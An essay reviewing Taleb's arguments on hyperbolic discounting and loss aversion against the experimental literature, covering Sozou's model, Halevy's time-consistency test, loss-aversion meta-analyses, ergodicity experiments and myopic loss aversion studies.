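Taleb recalls that at a conference at Columbia University, the economist David Laibson called it irrational to prefer one massage today to two tomorrow but to prefer two in a year and a day to one in a year. Someone who discounts the future at a constant rate r multiplies the value of a reward by e^(−rt) after a delay t. An extra day then reduces the value by the same proportion whenever it comes, so a person who won't wait a day for a second massage now shouldn't be willing to wait a day for one next year.

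Taleb asks what happens if the person offering the massage might not deliver. Suppose that there is a constant risk r of the offer falling through, but that the customer doesn't know r. She thinks it follows an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low risks are the likeliest and very high ones are possible. To find the chance that the offer survives until t, she averages e^(−rt) over all the values r might take:

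H(t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) (1/k) e^(−r/k) dr = (1/k) / (t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt).

This is the hyperbolic discount function that psychologists fit to people's choices. The discount rate at delay t is k/(1 + kt), which starts at k and falls towards zero. Offers from unreliable people tend to fall through early, so an offer that has lasted a year probably came from someone reliable, and waiting one more day adds little risk.

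If k is 2 per day, two massages tomorrow are worth 2/3 of a massage today, so the customer takes the one today. A massage in a year is worth 1/731 of one today, and two massages a day later are worth 2/733, so she prefers the two. Both of Laibson's preferences are rational on this calculation. But she has to be very suspicious to prefer one massage today to two tomorrow, because she must think tomorrow's will probably never happen.

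The biologist Peter Sozou had published this explanation in 1998. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) gives a more general version in which the risk follows a gamma distribution with mean k and shape n. The discount function becomes (1 + kt/n)^(−n), which is the exact hyperbola when n is 1 and approaches constant discounting as n grows. Taleb admits to "fudging" the distribution to get the hyperbola, and *Microfoundations of Discounting* (2019) criticises such derivations as ad hoc because they need one particular kind of uncertainty. The criticism applies only to the exact curve, since any uncertainty about a constant risk makes the discount rate fall with delay.

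How far the rate falls depends on the distribution. Taleb also considers a rate that is equally likely to be above or below its average by the same amount, and writes that preferences again become flat in the distant future. This is true only if the lower rate is zero. For example, if the rate is either 5 or 15 per cent, the effective rate starts at 10 per cent and never falls below 5.

The risk may also be too small to explain how steeply people discount. Tannira and Bettencourt report that the risk of death alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than the rates observed in people and animals. Broken promises would have to account for much of the difference, or people must be impatient for other reasons.

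Taleb cites *Hyperbolic Discounting Is Rational* (Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2009), which uses a different kind of uncertainty. Its agents don't know their own future discount rates. When the rate drifts up and down at random, the discount function can eventually shrink like 1/√t, far more slowly than any exponential. Farmer and Geanakoplos conclude that environmental policy should give the distant future much more weight than constant discounting allows.

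### Changing one's mind on the day

Economists worry more about what happens a year later than about the two preferences. Someone who planned to wait for two massages may give in on the day and take one. People who know this about themselves put money into accounts that are hard to withdraw from, and governments may want to help them.

Taleb's model does not produce this change of mind. If the offer still stands after a year, Bayes' rule lowers the customer's average estimate of the risk from 2 per day to 2/731. Two massages tomorrow are then worth 2 × 731/733, or about 1.995, so she waits, as she planned to. She would give in only if she ignored a year of evidence that the masseur keeps his word.

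Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, attributes the problem to this restarting of the clock. A father might discount his daughter's next seven years at 10 per cent and the ten after that at 5, because he expects her to grow more patient. He can stick to that plan as long as the rates are tied to fixed dates. He becomes inconsistent only if he applies 10 per cent to the next seven years again each year, so that the period discounted at 5 per cent never arrives.

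In some cases Sozou's model predicts the opposite of what people do. In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin discuss a person who decides in February to spend seven hours on a tax return on 1 April instead of eight hours on 15 April. As 1 April approaches, most people would put it off. But under Sozou's model, each week that the tax laws stay in force makes the task less likely to be cancelled, so the person should become more determined to do it early.

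Saito (2015), in *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences*, proves that the difficulty is general. If a person maximises expected utility and the chance of receiving a reward falls steadily towards zero as its date moves further away, that person will never reverse a choice just because time has passed, whatever the pattern of risk. People do reverse their choices if they show the common ratio effect, which means preferring a likelier small prize to a less likely large one but switching to the large one when both chances shrink in proportion. Prospect theory's weighting of probabilities can produce this effect, so one explanation for the reversals relies on the theory Taleb is attacking.

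Dasgupta and Maskin found a rational explanation by making the date of the reward uncertain. A blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. Suppose the raspberries hold 100 calories and should ripen in 10 days, and the blackberries hold 125 and should ripen in 20. Crows may strip either bush, at a rate of 5 per cent a day, and the fruit on each has a 4 per cent chance each day of ripening early. At the start the blackberries are worth 72 calories to the bird and the raspberries 68, so it watches the blackberries. By the end of the tenth day, if neither has ripened, the raspberries are worth 100 and the blackberries only 91, because much of the chance of their ripening early has gone, so the bird should switch. Evolution might have given people similar urges, which would serve them well when dates are uncertain but badly when dates are fixed.

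Hyperbolic discounting also follows from maximising reward per unit of time, a rule biologists have long used to describe foraging. Under this rule, $100 tomorrow is better than $150 the day after, because it yields $100 a day rather than $75. If both payments are delayed by ten days, the $150 is better, at $12.50 a day against $9.09. Someone who recalculates as the date approaches will therefore switch to the $100. The rule is sensible for an animal that can start looking for its next meal as soon as it has eaten, and it resembles Peters and Gell-Mann's advice to choose whatever makes wealth grow fastest. It suits Taleb's case better than the model he used, though it does not apply to a single choice with nothing to do afterwards.

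*Time Consistency* (Halevy 2015) tested whether people stick to their choices. In the main experiment, 117 first-year students at the University of British Columbia chose between $100 immediately and various sums a week later. They made the same choice about payments four and five weeks away, and four weeks later they chose again. If the students' impatience came from doubts about being paid, they should have been more patient about the distant payments and remained so when they chose again. Only 8 of the 117 fitted that pattern. But the experimenters had taken care to win the students' trust, so such doubts may matter more when a stranger makes the promise.

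Just over half of the students (61) changed their answers, and 37 of those became less patient as the payment drew near. Nearly half of these 37 had turned down every delayed payment on at least one list that offered $100 immediately, and Halevy suggests that students like these were short of cash. If so, taking the money may have been sensible, but for a reason unrelated to an unknown discount rate.

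## What experiments and investors' behaviour show

Fear of ruin and loss aversion can lead people to turn down different bets. Someone who fears ruin has reason to be cautious only when the stake is large compared with their wealth. Their choices should not depend on whether an experimenter calls an outcome a gain or a loss, or on how often they see their results. A loss-averse person is cautious about small sums too, and may choose differently when either of these changes.

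### Small stakes

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts* (Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, 2018) put λ at 1.31.

Brown and colleagues took each estimate as the original researchers had reported it, whatever their method. Walasek and colleagues used only published experiments that had gambles mixing gains and losses and whose raw data they could obtain. That left 19 estimates, which they recalculated with a single version of prospect theory. Large values also pull up the average in Brown and colleagues' bigger collection, where the median estimate is 1.69. Brown and colleagues found that unpublished papers reported a λ about 0.27 lower than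 published ones, which may mean that journals prefer strong results, though the difference could be due to chance.

Even the lower figure is too high for growth maximisation to explain. Someone who needs a potential gain of $131 to risk losing $100 would be maximising growth only if their entire wealth were about $420.

Other critics doubt that loss aversion exists as a general tendency. Gal and Rucker reviewed the evidence in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2017) and concluded that losses do not, on balance, affect people more than gains do. Gal's doubts began with a classic experiment in which people who have just received a mug ask more for it than others will pay. He got the usual result when he ran it as a graduate student in 2003, but he told Undark (*Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion*, 2021) that his subjects "just didn't really care very much". He suspected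 they kept their mugs, or their money, out of inertia. Taleb also doubts the measurements, but for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks subjects refuse bets because they have so much else to lose.

Gal and Rucker also suggested that the sums in some experiments are large for students, so that ordinary risk aversion could explain the refusals. Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, answered with data on 17,720 people, including more than 3,000 millionaires. Most of the data came from surveys that asked American households whether they would make various hypothetical investments. Only 25 per cent of people, and 22 per cent of the millionaires, would accept an even chance of winning $100 or losing $50, which has the same ratio of gain to loss as the toss that wins $200 or loses $100. A growth maximiser with $1 million would accept if the prize were a quarter of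 a cent more than the $50 loss.

The wording of the survey may have produced some of the refusals, so they are weaker evidence against ruin as the explanation than they appear. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, point out that in such lists the losses are mostly smaller than the gain and rise steadily from one question to the next. People may treat the list as a multiple-choice test and pick the best bargain. Someone who answered at random would seem to have a λ of about 3.5, which is within the range of averages that Mrkva and colleagues reported for the household surveys. Their respondents were not answering at random, since only about 4 per cent accepted an even chance of winning or losing $100. But because random answers can produce similar averages, the median of 2 is a better guide.

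Zeif and Yechiam got similar results when they gave the original questions to online participants. They then shuffled the questions, balanced the losses around the gain and offered a choice between the bet and nothing. With a prize of $100, more than half of the participants would now risk $50. For bets that won or lost the same amount, where about half should accept if λ is 1, they found:

| Amount won or lost | Share who took the bet |
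|---|---|
| $6 | 50.7% |
| $6, for real money | 68.5% |
| $10 | 63.8% |
| $20 | 49.8% |
| $40 | 34.5% |
| $100 | 33.5% |

Fear of ruin predicts that caution grows with the stake, so this pattern fits Taleb's argument better than a constant λ would, but the amounts do not fit it. Zeif and Yechiam put the average λ at 1.16 for losses of around $40 and 1.54 for losses of around $100. At either stake, a growth maximiser would be that cautious only if their total wealth were slightly under $300. The averages are rough, but both imply about the same wealth, which suggests that participants may have judged the bets against a small sum of spending money. That would be narrow framing, the habit that Taleb says experimenters wrongly attribute to their subjects.

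Many people are not loss averse. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered real-money bets to 3,000 people in representative samples of the American population, and estimated that about half have a λ below 1. In one sample of 1,000, 60 per cent accepted an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, a bet that loses a dollar on average. Only 28 per cent of 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh accepted it. Only 39 per cent of the general public preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90, so they were not fond of risk as such.

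People with a low λ, who are less loss averse, had fewer financial assets, although fear of ruin should make poorer people more cautious. They were also more likely to have gambled recently and to have suffered a financial shock. Taleb could argue that loss aversion protects people from these troubles, though hardship might equally have changed their attitude to losses. He could also note that people who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability were more loss averse, which is surprising if loss aversion is just a failure to think clearly. Chapman and colleagues argue that people with a low λ and people with a high λ both depart from rational choice, in opposite directions.

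### The same wealth, described differently

In a simpler test, reported in their 1979 paper on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky asked 70 people to imagine receiving 1,000 Israeli pounds and then choosing between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000 or nothing; 84 per cent chose the sure 500. They asked 68 others to imagine receiving 2,000 and then choosing between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing; 69 per cent chose the gamble.

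In both problems, the safe option leaves a person 1,500 richer, and the gamble leaves them either 1,000 or 2,000 richer. Anyone who judges these options by their effect on survival, or on the growth of wealth, must choose the same one both times. Taleb's other considerations don't change this, because a scratched car or a long series of similar choices would affect both problems equally. The threat of ruin can sometimes justify a gamble, as when the safe option only delays bankruptcy, but here even the worst outcome leaves the person better off than before.

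The reversal supports the idea that people judge outcomes as changes from a reference point, which loss aversion requires, but it isn't evidence about the size of λ. In the second problem λ cancels out, as it does in Taleb's insurance example. With Tversky and Kahneman's later exponent of 0.88, a loss of 500 counts for 237 times λ, and an even chance of losing 1,000 counts for 218 times λ, so the gamble seems less bad whatever λ is. The original questions were hypothetical and the samples small, but Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put most of the paper's problems to about 4,000 people in 19 countries in 2020 and found the same patterns in nearly all of them, though often in weaker form.

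### When wealth multiplies

The best experimental evidence for Peters's theory comes from a Copenhagen study, *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2019), which tested 18 volunteers in a brain scanner on two days. The volunteers started each day with 1,000 kroner, about $155, and watched various images to learn how each changed this sum. On one day each image added or subtracted a fixed amount of up to 428 kroner. On the other, each image multiplied the volunteer's money by a fixed factor, from about a half to about two. The volunteers then made 312 choices a day between pairs of gambles, each with an even chance of producing one of two images. At the end of each day, the experimenters applied ten outcomes to each volunteer's money, picked at random from the gambles that the volunteer had chosen.

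Someone who wants their wealth to grow as fast as possible should have a risk aversion of 0 when gambles add to or subtract from wealth, and 1 when gambles multiply it. The volunteers' most likely values were about 0.15 and 1.15. Every volunteer was more risk averse on the day with multiplicative gambles, by an average of 1.001. An economist who assumes that each person has a single, unchanging utility function would have predicted no difference.

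Despite the close match, the volunteers did not always choose as growth maximisers would. On each day, 25 of the choices were between a gamble that was better for linear utility and one that was better for logarithmic utility. On the multiplicative day, the volunteers favoured the logarithmic option 72 per cent of the time, as growth maximisation predicts. On the additive day they split almost evenly, when a growth maximiser would have favoured the linear option. Meder and colleagues also found that growth maximisation predicted the choices better than prospect theory did, but their version of prospect theory had to use the same parameter values on both days. They do not generalise beyond their volunteers, who could not end the experiment in debt.

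The volunteers also seem to have ignored whatever money they had outside the laboratory, so if they were maximising growth, it was only the growth of their money in the experiment. A growth maximiser who owns only 1,000 kroner would be indifferent to a gamble that is equally likely to double or halve it. With another 50,000 kroner in the bank, the same person would value the gamble at about 245 kroner, nearly its full average gain of 250. A risk aversion of 1 is therefore right for someone whose whole fortune is the money in the experiment, but far too high for almost anyone else.

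Ford and Kay object that Peters's programme tries to do without psychology, which they consider fundamental to any general theory of decisions under uncertainty. The Copenhagen result illustrates their point, because Peters's theory cannot predict a choice without specifying which wealth the person has in mind. Hulme and colleagues reply that the theory's predictions differ from those of expected utility theory, and that laboratory experiments have confirmed the predictions of Peters's theory. This is a fair answer to the charge that the theory is empty, but it does not settle what people count as their wealth.

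In a later experiment, *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) stated the outcomes in euros or as multipliers, so respondents did not have to learn what images meant. Respondents chose between gambles with the same average outcome but different spreads, according to *The Brussels Experiment*, a blog post from the university VUB. The gamble with the smaller spread makes wealth grow faster if outcomes multiply it, but both gambles produce equal growth if outcomes are added. Time pressure moved choices towards faster growth only in the multiplicative version. This suggests that people do not need to work out growth rates to respond to them.

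In *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026) updated people's wealth after every choice, which the Copenhagen team had not done. They again found strong evidence that people take different risks when the dynamics change. Peters co-wrote the paper, and members of his programme worked on all three experiments, so a replication by sceptics would be valuable. None of the three experiments shows that people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain because they fear ruin.

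### How often people look

A person who cares only about ruin should hold the same investments however often they look at their account, because looking does not change the balance. Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters tested this in 1997 with about 80 students at Tilburg University. In each of nine rounds, students received 200 Dutch cents and could bet any part of it. They had a two-in-three chance of losing the stake and a one-in-three chance of winning two and a half times as much, for an average gain of a sixth of the stake. One group chose a stake and saw the result every round. The other chose a stake for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result. The first group bet about 50 per cent of its money and the second about 67 per cent.

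Myopic loss aversion predicts this difference. A single round loses money two times in three, while three rounds together lose money less than 30 per cent of the time. For someone who otherwise values every cent equally, a single round is worth playing if λ is below 1.25, and a block of three if λ is below about 1.56. The risk of ruin cannot explain the difference, because students received fresh money each round and could not go bust. Taleb advises gamblers to cut their stakes after a loss. The second group could not do this, so by his reasoning it should have been the more cautious one.

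Economists have since argued over whether the students responded to the feedback or to having to commit for three rounds. Charles Bellemare and colleagues found in 2005 that changing the feedback alone was enough to produce the effect. Thomas Langer and Martin Weber reported in 2008 that commitment mattered much more than feedback.

Thaler, Tversky, Kahneman and Alan Schwartz ran a longer experiment, also in 1997, in which 80 students at Berkeley divided money between two unnamed funds that behaved like shares and bonds. Some students made 200 decisions and saw the returns after each one, as if monthly. Others made 25 decisions, as if yearly, or only five. At the end, all of them chose a division that would stay fixed for another 400 periods. Students who had seen monthly returns put about 40 per cent into shares, and those who had seen yearly returns put in about 70 per cent. For another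 group, the experimenters raised the monthly returns so that neither fund ever lost money, and these students also put most of their money into shares.

In 2005 Michael Haigh and John List published a repeat of Gneezy and Potters's experiment with 54 futures and options traders from the Chicago Board of Trade and 64 students. The students bet about 51 per cent of their money with frequent feedback and 62 per cent with infrequent feedback. The traders bet about 45 and 75 per cent, so they responded more strongly than the students did. The traders' results matter here because Taleb trusts people who bear their own losses, and he might dismiss a study of students playing with other people's money.

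A defender of Taleb could say that the traders brought a sensible habit from work. A trader who borrows to hold a position may have to sell after a bad day, even if the position would have recovered within a month, so short-term losses can be ruinous. But the traders bet less when they saw each result even though the experiment had no lenders or forced sales, so if the habit began as protection against ruin, they applied it where there was no such risk.

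Francis Larson, List and Robert Metcalfe ran the test in a realistic trading environment in 2016. Professional traders who received price information infrequently invested 33 per cent more in risky assets than those who received it frequently, and made 53 per cent more profit. This suggests that seeing prices often cost traders money, but a short trial cannot show how those who invested more in risky assets would fare in a rare crash, the danger that worries Taleb most.

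The evidence from ordinary savers is mixed. Israeli regulators stopped retirement funds from displaying returns for periods shorter than a year, though savers could still find the figures elsewhere. Maya Shaton found in a 2017 paper that savers then traded less and moved towards riskier funds. But John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian reported in the same year that showing people returns less often did not affect how much they put into shares when the experiment was more like real investing. The effect also weakened when they changed the pattern of returns or made participants wait several days for the results. Myopic loss aversion explains the laboratory results much better than fear of ruin does, but it may explain less of what investors do with their savings.

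### Whether behavioural economists call it a mistake

Behavioural economists have been more cautious about whether loss aversion is justified than Taleb suggests. In a 1991 paper on loss aversion in choices without risk, Tversky and Kahneman wrote that the question has no general answer. They proposed judging each case by what people go on to experience. A person has good reason to weigh a loss more heavily if giving something up will hurt more than gaining it would please, but the extra weight is harder to defend if the pain will soon fade.

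In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman put the ratio of gain to loss that people usually require at between 1.5 and 2.5, but added that it may be infinite when a loss would be ruinous or threaten their way of life. He advised people offered a small favourable bet to remember that they will face many over a lifetime and will win some and lose some. He limited this advice to bets that are independent of one another and too small to make a person worry about their total wealth, and he excluded long shots. Taleb could accept most of those conditions. They disagree mainly about whether people who refuse a small bet in an experiment are thinking of larger dangers. Kahneman also disliked hearing that his work had proved people irrational, because he thought it showed only that the rational-agent model describes them badly.

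Thaler is more willing to speak of mistakes, but he does not always blame the person who refuses the bet. In *Misbehaving* (2015) he describes asking executives at one company whether they would take on a project with an even chance of making $2 million or losing $1 million. Almost all declined, but their chief executive wanted all of the projects. The executives expected little reward for success and feared losing their jobs if they failed. Thaler faults the chief executive for creating those incentives. This is very close to Taleb's argument about background risk, but Thaler identifies the risk and asks the executives about it.

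In *The Winner's Curse* (2025), Thaler and the University of Chicago economist Alex Imas revisit the findings that Thaler began collecting in the 1980s under the title "Anomalies", and argue that the main ones have held up. Thaler's columns defined an anomaly as a result that is hard to explain as rational choice without implausible assumptions. By that definition, loss aversion counts against the standard theory whether or not it harms anyone. To remove it from the list, Taleb would have to show that his assumptions about ruin and hidden risks are plausible for the bets in question.

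Neither Thaler nor Kahneman appears to have published a direct reply to Taleb on loss aversion. Most economists who dispute these ideas, including Doctor and colleagues, Toda, and Ford and Kay, address the claims themselves or Peters's version of them.
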